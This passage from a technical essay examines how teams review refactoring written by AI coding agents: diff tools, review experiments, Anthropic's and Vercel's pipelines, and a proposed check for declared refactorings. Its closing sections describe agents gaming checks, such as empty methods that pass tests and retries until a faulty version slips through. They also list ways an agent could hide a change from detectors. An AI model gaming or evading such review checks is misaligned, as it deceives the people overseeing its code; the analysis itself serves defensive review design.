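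Escobar, Sandoval Alcocer and colleagues tested *Spike*, a plug-in that colours changed code inside the editor IntelliJ IDEA. Five professional engineers, with one to three years' experience, each studied two large commits and wrote a commit message for each. They used Spike for one commit and GitHub's diff for the other. GitHub's diff had an extension that displayed RefactoringMiner's results, so the study compared two refactoring-aware views. In standard questionnaires on usability and workload, three engineers preferred Spike on both counts, and the other two found it slightly more demanding. The engineers did equally well with either tool, but their task was to describe the changes, not to look for mistakes.

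Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite "experiments with professional developers" to show that syntax-tree diffs make complex changes easier to understand. They are referring to this study, which is weak evidence because it had only five participants.

Some of Escobar and colleagues' observations are more relevant to oversight than the ratings. Spike colours each file's icon by its number of changes. Participants sometimes scrolled past files with few changes, and one mostly opened files with many. Spike also hides deleted code behind an icon, and two participants thought the icon referred to the line beside it, which was still in the program. If an agent deleted a permission check from an otherwise unchanged file, both features would make the deletion easier to miss.

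### An experiment that counted defects

Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, did count the defects reviewers found, but they tested separate pull requests instead of a refactoring-aware view. Their 28 participants were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. Each reviewed the same two changes to a small Java game: a refactoring that moved a method's logic from the enemy classes to their parent class, and a new feature that controlled one of the enemies. The changes totaled about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in separate pull requests.

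| Outcome, 14 reviewers in each group | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined pull request wrongly complained that only one class in the hierarchy used a certain method. Separating the changes seems to have stopped reviewers from objecting to sound code, but there is no sign that it helped them find defects. Both groups missed more than half of the defects, and only one of the 28 people found the third defect.

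The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the results fit anything from a true improvement of about a quarter to a decline of about half. Separation may help more in a large pull request than in one of 100 lines. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students completed review tasks better, in about the same time, after a tool had separated the changes.

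Review time doesn't measure how many defects reviewers find. *Deciphering refactoring branch dynamics in modern code review* analysed 2,154 reviews in the Qt projects and found that reviews of refactoring from a branch called "Refactor" took significantly less time than others. Developers also explained their intentions less often on that branch. The reviews may have been quick because refactoring is easy to check on its own, or because reviewers looked less carefully at anything labelled "Refactor".

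### Folding and over-reliance

Some tools hide refactored code as well as labelling it. *RefactorInsight* (2021) describes an IntelliJ IDEA plug-in that automatically folds detected refactorings and replaces them with short descriptions, so that users can concentrate on changes to behaviour. Its evaluation reports a median processing time of under 0.2 seconds per commit.

The objection to folding is that it also encourages reviewers to skip the hidden code. A reviewer who sees a red block and a green block in an ordinary diff has some reason to compare them. A label such as "moved unchanged" removes that reason, so a wrong label could do more harm than no label. Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions reported in their trial by hand and found that ten (13.2%) were false. RAID and Git's colouring of moved lines both leave the whole diff on the screen, so a reviewer can still notice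 such a mistake. In a folding view, the reviewer would have to open the fold first.

Whether folding does more harm than good depends on how much reviewers catch without it. Suppose five moved functions each contain a harmful edit, and reviewers of an ordinary diff notice two. If a folding view shows four of the edits and wrongly hides the fifth, reviewers who notice three of the four do better than with the ordinary diff. If it hides four, they can find at most one, which is worse. Averages also matter less when someone is trying to deceive the reviewer, because a person or agent that knows what the tool hides can put the harmful edit there. Ruderich had the same worry about very short blocks in Git.

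Some evidence suggests that review aids change where people look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment where 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review written by a language model. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of work. Developers who started from the automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more low-severity problems than the others but no more high-severity ones, and they were no faster or more confident.

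The experiment doesn't show that the automated review made people miss serious problems they would otherwise have found. It also tested comments on suspicious code, not labels on supposedly safe code. Folding might well have a stronger effect, since reviewers can still glance at code that has no comment, but not at code that is hidden. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust automated reviews too much. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, where developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close their pull requests.

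### Folding only identical code

A sensible reply to the objection is to fold a moved block only if its old and new versions are identical after normalisation, and to show every edit inside a move. Normalisation removes differences known to be harmless, such as indentation in Java. The name of the refactoring then doesn't determine what is hidden. A tool could still label `roomiest` as an extracted method, but its loop would stay open because the operator differs, as would `secure_foo` because its statements are in a different order.

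The normalisation has to be narrow, because each extra rule saves some reading but could also hide a harmful edit. Indentation can change what a Python program does, so a tool can't ignore it there. A tool can safely ignore a renamed variable only if the rename is consistent and the new name doesn't already refer to something else.

A strict rule leaves more harmless code on the screen, including many of the small rewrites that Someya and colleagues catalogued. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when an agent wrote the code, and strictness matters even more if a team wants to approve folded code automatically.

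Even this rule doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, as the `super.k()` example showed, so the label should be "text unchanged". The tool should keep the block open if a name in it now refers to something else.

Another approach is to mark suspicious edits and leave everything else visible. RefDistiller, which looks for missing and extra edits in a refactoring, detected 97% of the faults that Alves planted. Generated tests had missed 24% of the faults it detected. These results don't measure how reviewers respond to the warnings. After reading them, reviewers might pay less attention to the remaining code, as the developers with automated reviews did. None of the studies of reviewers described here compared either design with an ordinary diff.

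### CodeRabbit's semantic view

Developers can already use a commercial view of this kind. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, announced a semantic view in *The diff says 1,400 lines. The change is six* (May 2026). The view shows a moved block as a move and marks only the edited part of a line. The surrounding interface groups related changes, puts foundational changes before the code that depends on them, and adds a plain-language summary to each part. Reviewers can switch between the semantic view and the usual ones. The interface was in early access on GitHub when it was announced.

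CodeRabbit's announcement gives no detection figures and doesn't explain how the view matches blocks, so a reviewer can't tell how often a "moved" label will be wrong. The 1,400 lines are an extreme illustration, not a measurement. More than 99% of that diff is noise, whereas refactorings made up 4.6% of the changed lines in the two projects that Ge and colleagues examined. Those were older projects written by people, and an agent's pull request could contain far more moved code, but a buyer shouldn't expect savings like those in the title.

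### Seeing a change and knowing whether to trust it

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem for reviewers is trust calibration, or giving each part of a change as much attention as its risk deserves, and that better diffs don't address it. The researchers, who work at Lund University and at JetBrains, the maker of IntelliJ IDEA, point out that a reviewer usually knows a colleague's strengths and can ask why the colleague wrote something. An agent presents simple and risky code with the same confidence, and its explanations may be unreliable, so the reviewer has to read every line.

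Heander and colleagues began with a workshop where 17 practitioners wrote down 64 challenges in reviewing AI-generated changes to several files. When the practitioners voted on which groups of challenges were dangerous, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. But the most common individual topics were broken code (13 mentions) and misunderstood intent (8). The researchers set these two aside because they thought it better to address them while the agent was generating the code, which is partly why they emphasize trust.

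Seven of the practitioners returned to help design a workflow that goes from an overview to single files and then to "chunks". A chunk is the smallest set of edits that a developer can apply together without breaking compilation or the tests. The researchers' prototype also rates the risk of each file and line, treating rarely changed code as riskier, and shows an AI judge's verdicts as traffic lights.

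Heander and colleagues received 97 responses to the follow-up survey and discarded 54 as written by language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. The respondents had watched an animated demonstration but hadn't reviewed any code with the prototype, so the survey measured their opinions rather than time saved or defects found.

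JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) goes further and calls understanding what changed "the easy part". That is too optimistic for moved code. A reviewer has to notice an edit, such as the changed operator in `roomiest`, before deciding whether to trust it. But seeing the edit clearly isn't always enough, as the `getTokenList` example showed.

Reviewers could also over-rely on the proposed traffic lights, since a green light gives them the same reason to skip code as a "moved unchanged" label does. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a language model, and recommend that the interface show the judge's verdicts as probabilities and leave the decision to the reviewer.

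## How could such tools fit into the review of agents' code?

Teams that rely on coding agents already run many automated checks, so a refactoring-aware tool would have to work alongside them. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has publicly described a system of such checks in detail.

### The Claude Code pipeline

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an account written with two colleagues, follows a typical change from the author's machine to the users:

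1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious code. A second agent then reviews the diff with a fresh context, so it doesn't start from the first agent's reasoning.
2. On every pull request, automated checks run the tests on several platforms and build the product. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review also block the merge.
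4. A classifier, which here rates the risk of a change, decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some files always need a person.
5. A merge queue repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest version of the code.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before everyone else, and the team can switch a change off or undo it.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have grown. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%.

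The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and watches reverts and incidents to check that this does no harm. But reverts are a weak check on moved code, because the team reverts a pull request only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that pull request and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. A storage program with the `roomiest` bug would work normally until a block exactly filled the largest free space, and whoever saw that failure might never connect it with a refactoring from months before.

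The account appeared in mid-October, when pull requests from September had had only a few weeks to cause problems. The models may also have improved over the summer, so the figures can't show how much any one layer contributed.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* offers a better comparison because the company kept a control group. A language model sorted pull requests by risk, and 671 low-risk ones skipped human review. Vercel reverted none of them, compared with two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. The true revert rate for the unreviewed group could still be as high as about 0.6%, and a revert rate misses the same problems here as at Anthropic. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had rated high-risk and a person had approved.

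Wang's diagram of a typical change doesn't include a refactoring detector or a structure-aware diff among the layers. A reviewing agent may well work out for itself that a function has moved, but no layer requires it to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team had a problem with a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. Moved code looks new in a line diff, so matching it to its original location could help an AI reviewer separate old problems from new ones. It's unclear whether moved code caused the team's problem.

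### Systems that already use a detector

Two research systems give a refactoring detector's output to a language model while the code is still being written. For the SWE-Refactor benchmark, Xu and colleagues built a developer agent and a reviewer agent from GPT-4o-mini. The developer writes the refactored code. The reviewer runs a style checker and a refactoring detector such as RefactoringMiner, then tells the developer whether the refactoring is valid and what to improve.

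The pair completed 579 of the 1,099 refactorings, compared with 438 for a single prompt to the same model. More than half of the gain came from Extract and Move Method, where successes rose from 33 to 115 out of 142. A refactoring counted as successful if it compiled, passed the tests and was detected by RefactoringMiner. Part of the gain may therefore be circular, because the reviewer agent could pass on feedback from RefactoringMiner.

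Still, the detector caught failures that the project's tests missed. Some of the pair's attempts were empty methods, which compiled and passed the tests but didn't contain the requested refactoring.

Xu and colleagues also tried a stronger agent, GPT-5.1-Codex, on a sample of 200 refactorings. It completed 138 of 167 single refactorings but only 13 of 33 that combined two operations. In most of its failures, it did only part of what the prompt requested or made a different change. If an agent described such work by repeating its instructions, the description would be wrong.

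Tian and colleagues' repair method, RefUntangle, handles refactoring mixed into a fix. A language model receives the issue, the patch and RefactoringMiner's list of refactorings, and judges whether each refactoring is necessary and safe. RefUntangle keeps those that are both, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and removes unnecessary ones even if they are safe. The model then writes a new patch.

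Tian and colleagues tested this with two models, on patches that had at least one doubtful refactoring and hadn't resolved their issue:

| Model | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 94 (19.75%) | 141 (29.62%) | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 70 (18.92%) | 174 (47.03%) | 16 |

The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, averaged over the two models. Six patches per model that had compiled before no longer did.

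The improvement is large, but Tian and colleagues measured it only on patches that had already failed. The results therefore don't show how often RefUntangle would break working code, which matters because a team reviewing a new pull request doesn't yet know whether the code works. Some of the gain may also come from giving a model another attempt. Compiling is also weak evidence that a patch works, since only 22 of the 846 attempts produced one that newly passed the tests.

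### A design for declared refactoring

The proposed design below combines parts that researchers and companies have mostly tried separately. Its purpose is to show a reviewer which edits still need attention after an agent has restructured code.

**Step 1: separate and declare.** The coding agent puts its refactoring in a pull request of its own, with a declaration that a program can read. For the storage example, it might be:

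```
refactoring: Extract Method
from: choose(Tier, long)
to: roomiest(Tier, long)
behaviour change: none
```

This gives the later steps a specific claim to check, unlike a description such as "clean up directory selection". In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that improving single stages of code review isn't enough, because a useful review comment depends on whether somebody recorded the reasons for the change when opening the pull request.

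The second step is to repeat the refactoring or, where that isn't possible, to detect it. To repeat it, a deterministic tool applies the declared refactoring to the old code, and the pipeline compares the result with the agent's version. If the two are identical apart from harmless formatting, the agent has made no other edits.

Code editors already have commands for renaming functions and moving files, and at least one coding agent uses them. *Refactoring made right* describes how Kiro, an agent from Amazon Web Services, calls these commands instead of rewriting the text. In one example, renaming `get_loose_identifier` affects eight references and three imports in four files. An agent that searched for the old name and replaced it missed some of them, while the rename command updated them all in one call. *Refactoring made right* gives examples but no success rates.

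An exact match doesn't prove that the program behaves as before, because the editor's command may have a bug. Eclipse, for example, would reproduce the faulty `super.k()` move exactly. But a match lets the reviewer judge one named operation instead of every line it touched.

For `roomiest`, the comparison would expose the changed operator. Here the first line comes from the tool and the second from the agent:

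```
-        if (dir.free() >= most) {
+        if (dir.free() > most) {
```

The reviewer would probably also see some harmless differences. For example, an editor might pass `best` to the new method as a parameter, whereas the agent declared a new variable. Programmers can extract the same code in several equally good ways, so repeating the refactoring works better for renames and file moves.

If no tool can repeat the operation, a refactoring detector compares the two versions and checks its list of refactorings against the declared list. Any refactoring that appears in only one list goes to a reviewer. Even if the lists match, the pipeline also has to check the edits inside the matched code, since the list for `roomiest` wouldn't show the changed operator.

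**Step 3: Review the residual change.** A person or an AI reviewer examines every edit that the declared refactoring doesn't require, alongside the old code it came from. The display collapses a moved block only if its text is unchanged and its names still refer to the same things.

**Step 4 runs tests on both versions.** The project's own tests run first, followed by generated tests designed to make the two versions give different results. A language model also reads the diff and gives a verdict, which the pipeline keeps separate from the test results.

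**Step 5 treats a declaration as unverified if any check returns no result.** Each check can confirm the declaration, contradict it or return nothing. If a result is missing, the pull request gets an ordinary review of the whole diff. Tools often return nothing, as PurityChecker did for 65% of the commits in one evaluation. A pipeline that treated a missing result as approval would have accepted all of those commits.

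Vercel's classifier has the opposite default. It has to quote evidence from the diff before it gives a rating, and Vercel says it rates a change as low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk. Vercel also tuned it to err towards false alarms, and it rates 92% of security changes as high-risk. Defaulting to low-risk is reasonable for a colour change in a style sheet, but it would be dangerous for a method that moved word for word, because the diff may contain no evidence of risk.

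### Connecting the result to approvals

The pipeline then has to determine from these results who must approve the change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a team sets how many people must approve changes to particular files. A rule can depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's assessment of, for example, how risky the change is. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts.

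The policy's rules can't use the results of automated tests and similar checks, so a refactoring check run this way would have to be a separate requirement in GitHub. It could block a merge, but the policy couldn't use its result to require fewer human reviewers.

That may be the right arrangement anyway. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. Under that rule, a contradicted or unverified declaration would add a reviewer, while a confirmed one would leave the usual number in place. The team would spend less time reading but would not require fewer approvals. Before requiring fewer, it would need to know how often the checks wrongly confirm a declaration.

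The policy file has an observe mode that reports decisions without enforcing them. A team could start a refactoring check the same way and compare its results with what human reviewers find before relying on it.

### What each step costs

| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Separate pull request | Another round of tests and approval, and an intermediate version that has to work |
| Repeating the refactoring | Editor tools configured for the project, which cover only some operations |
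| Detecting the refactoring | Little computing time, but people have to deal with wrong and missing reports |
| Reviewing the residual | A person's time, or the price of an AI review |
| Tests on both versions | Two working builds, and a language model to write the tests |
| Unverified results | An ordinary review of the whole diff |

Putting refactorings in separate pull requests is sometimes impractical. If a new feature needs an extra method parameter, a pull request that adds only the parameter may make little sense. The benefit to reviewers is also uncertain. In an experiment by Di Biase and colleagues, separate pull requests didn't help people find more defects.

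AI review is the easiest cost to estimate. Anthropic sells a version of its own review system, in which several agents examine each pull request. According to Augment Code's guide to the system, a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. This share doesn't measure how many of the comments prevent a defect. Asking one model whether a small residual changes behaviour should cost far less than a search for every kind of bug.

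### A thousand refactoring pull requests

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pull requests declared as refactoring only, and 20 of them change behaviour. The 20 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often declared refactoring changes behaviour. Ayub and colleagues' evaluation on 183 commits provides rates for two of the checks.

GPT-5, reading only the diff, recognised 87 of 95 behaviour changes and raised false alarms on 16 of 88 harmless commits. At those rates it would catch 20 × 87 ÷ 95, or about 18, of the 20, and raise 980 × 16 ÷ 88, or about 178, false alarms. The same calculation for SemaDiff, which runs tests that GPT-5 writes, gives the second row:

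| Check | Behaviour changes caught | Wrongly cleared | False alarms | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, verdict only | 18 | 2 | 178 | 0 |
| SemaDiff with GPT-5 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 23 |

Only about one in 11 of GPT-5's warnings would be right. In the original evaluation, 84% were right because more than half of the commits changed behaviour. Here only 2% do, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false warnings than true ones. If 200 of the 1,000 changed behaviour instead of 20, more than half of the warnings would be right.

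The zero in the second row is also uncertain, because a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still produce none in 88 commits. That rate would mean about 30 false alarms here. GPT-5's 178 could be anywhere from about 110 to 270.

A team that runs both checks can deal with the clearest cases first. The 11 or so pull requests with a failing test can go straight back to the agent, with the test attached. If GPT-5 also flagged all of those, about 185 warnings would remain, and about seven of them would be real. At ten minutes each, a person would need roughly 31 hours to check them, compared with 167 hours to read all 1,000 pull requests. But someone who has to dismiss 25 harmless changes for each real problem may start to dismiss the real ones too.

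Repeating the refactoring could help most at this point. If a deterministic tool exactly reproduced 400 of the 980 harmless pull requests, and the team accepted those without asking GPT-5, false alarms would fall from 178 to about 105. The figure of 400 is only illustrative, and the reduction depends on the tool's own refactorings being safe. Still, the example suggests that refactoring-aware comparison may be more useful for clearing harmless changes than for finding harmful ones.

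These estimates are probably too favourable to the language model, because the behaviour changes in the evaluation included added functionality, which is easy to spot in a diff. The 20 pull requests in this example are all described as pure refactoring, so their behaviour changes would more often be subtle, like the changed operator in `roomiest`. But a model newer than GPT-5 would perform better.

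### Why the checks may miss the same changes

If the two checks made independent mistakes, running both would miss 20 × 8 ÷ 95 × 42 ÷ 95, or about 0.7 of the 20 behaviour changes. The 42 misses include SemaDiff's missing results. If every change that GPT-5 overlooked in the diff also passed its tests, running both would miss about 1.7, and the tests would catch nothing extra.

The methods will probably miss some of the same mistakes, because a subtle change is hard for all of them. The same model also supplies both the verdict and the tests. If its verdict overlooks that a caller might modify the list from `getTokenList`, its tests probably won't cover that case either. A mistake in one tool's output can also cause mistakes later in the review. If a detector pairs an extracted method with the wrong old code, a reviewer who sees only the residual will compare the wrong code.

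In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer Anthropic describes is Claude, so several of them voting on a finding may share a blind spot. In paddo's own trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company succeeded.

paddo also counted 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, according to Claude's own check of the findings. The count is rough. Twelve of the 29 came from one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The logs also have no comparison with a second review by Claude, so some of the gain may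 come from reviewing twice. They still support using different models for the author, the verdict and the tests, which costs little extra.

### Agents that adapt to a check

The rates in the calculation come from commits whose authors weren't trying to satisfy SemaDiff or GPT-5, so they may not apply to an agent that sees a check's result and tries again until it passes. The empty methods in SWE-Refactor are a simple example of code that met the tests' requirements without doing the task.

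Repeated attempts can defeat a fairly good check. GPT-5 missed about 8.4% of the behaviour changes in the evaluation. Suppose an agent has misunderstood its task and keeps submitting different versions of the same faulty refactoring. If each version had an independent 8.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or about 58%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a warning often leads an agent to fix the bug. But a faulty version can pass without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the pipeline keeps rejecting versions until one passes. Training could have the same effect if developers reward a model for passing the check.

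An agent trying to hide a change could learn which edits the detector ignores, put the change in a configuration file that the tool doesn't compare, or choose a refactoring that alters behaviour without any edit to the moved text. A check for exact repetition is harder to exploit than a model's judgment because it allows no extra edits, but it doesn't prevent the last tactic.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces the problem. The Claude Code team introduced a limit for a different reason, after a pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. For a refactoring check, the pipeline should also show the human reviewer how many versions failed before the final one. Keeping some of the tests hidden from the agent would help too.

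The agent also mustn't be able to weaken the check. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. Mawer warns that the product's permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer agents unprotected. A declaration checker would need the same protection for its settings, its list of harmless edits and its tests.

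A team could test whether the check still works by planting known behaviour changes in copies of real refactorings. This would be much faster than auditing pull requests that the check cleared. At the rates above, fewer than two of about 800 cleared pull requests would be bad, and a random sample of 50 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The Claude Code team similarly turns each past incident into a test for its AI reviewer, but incidents include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Planted changes can also cover mistakes that tend to go unnoticed, such as a moved method whose names now refer to something else, and a team can replace them once agents have learned to avoid them.
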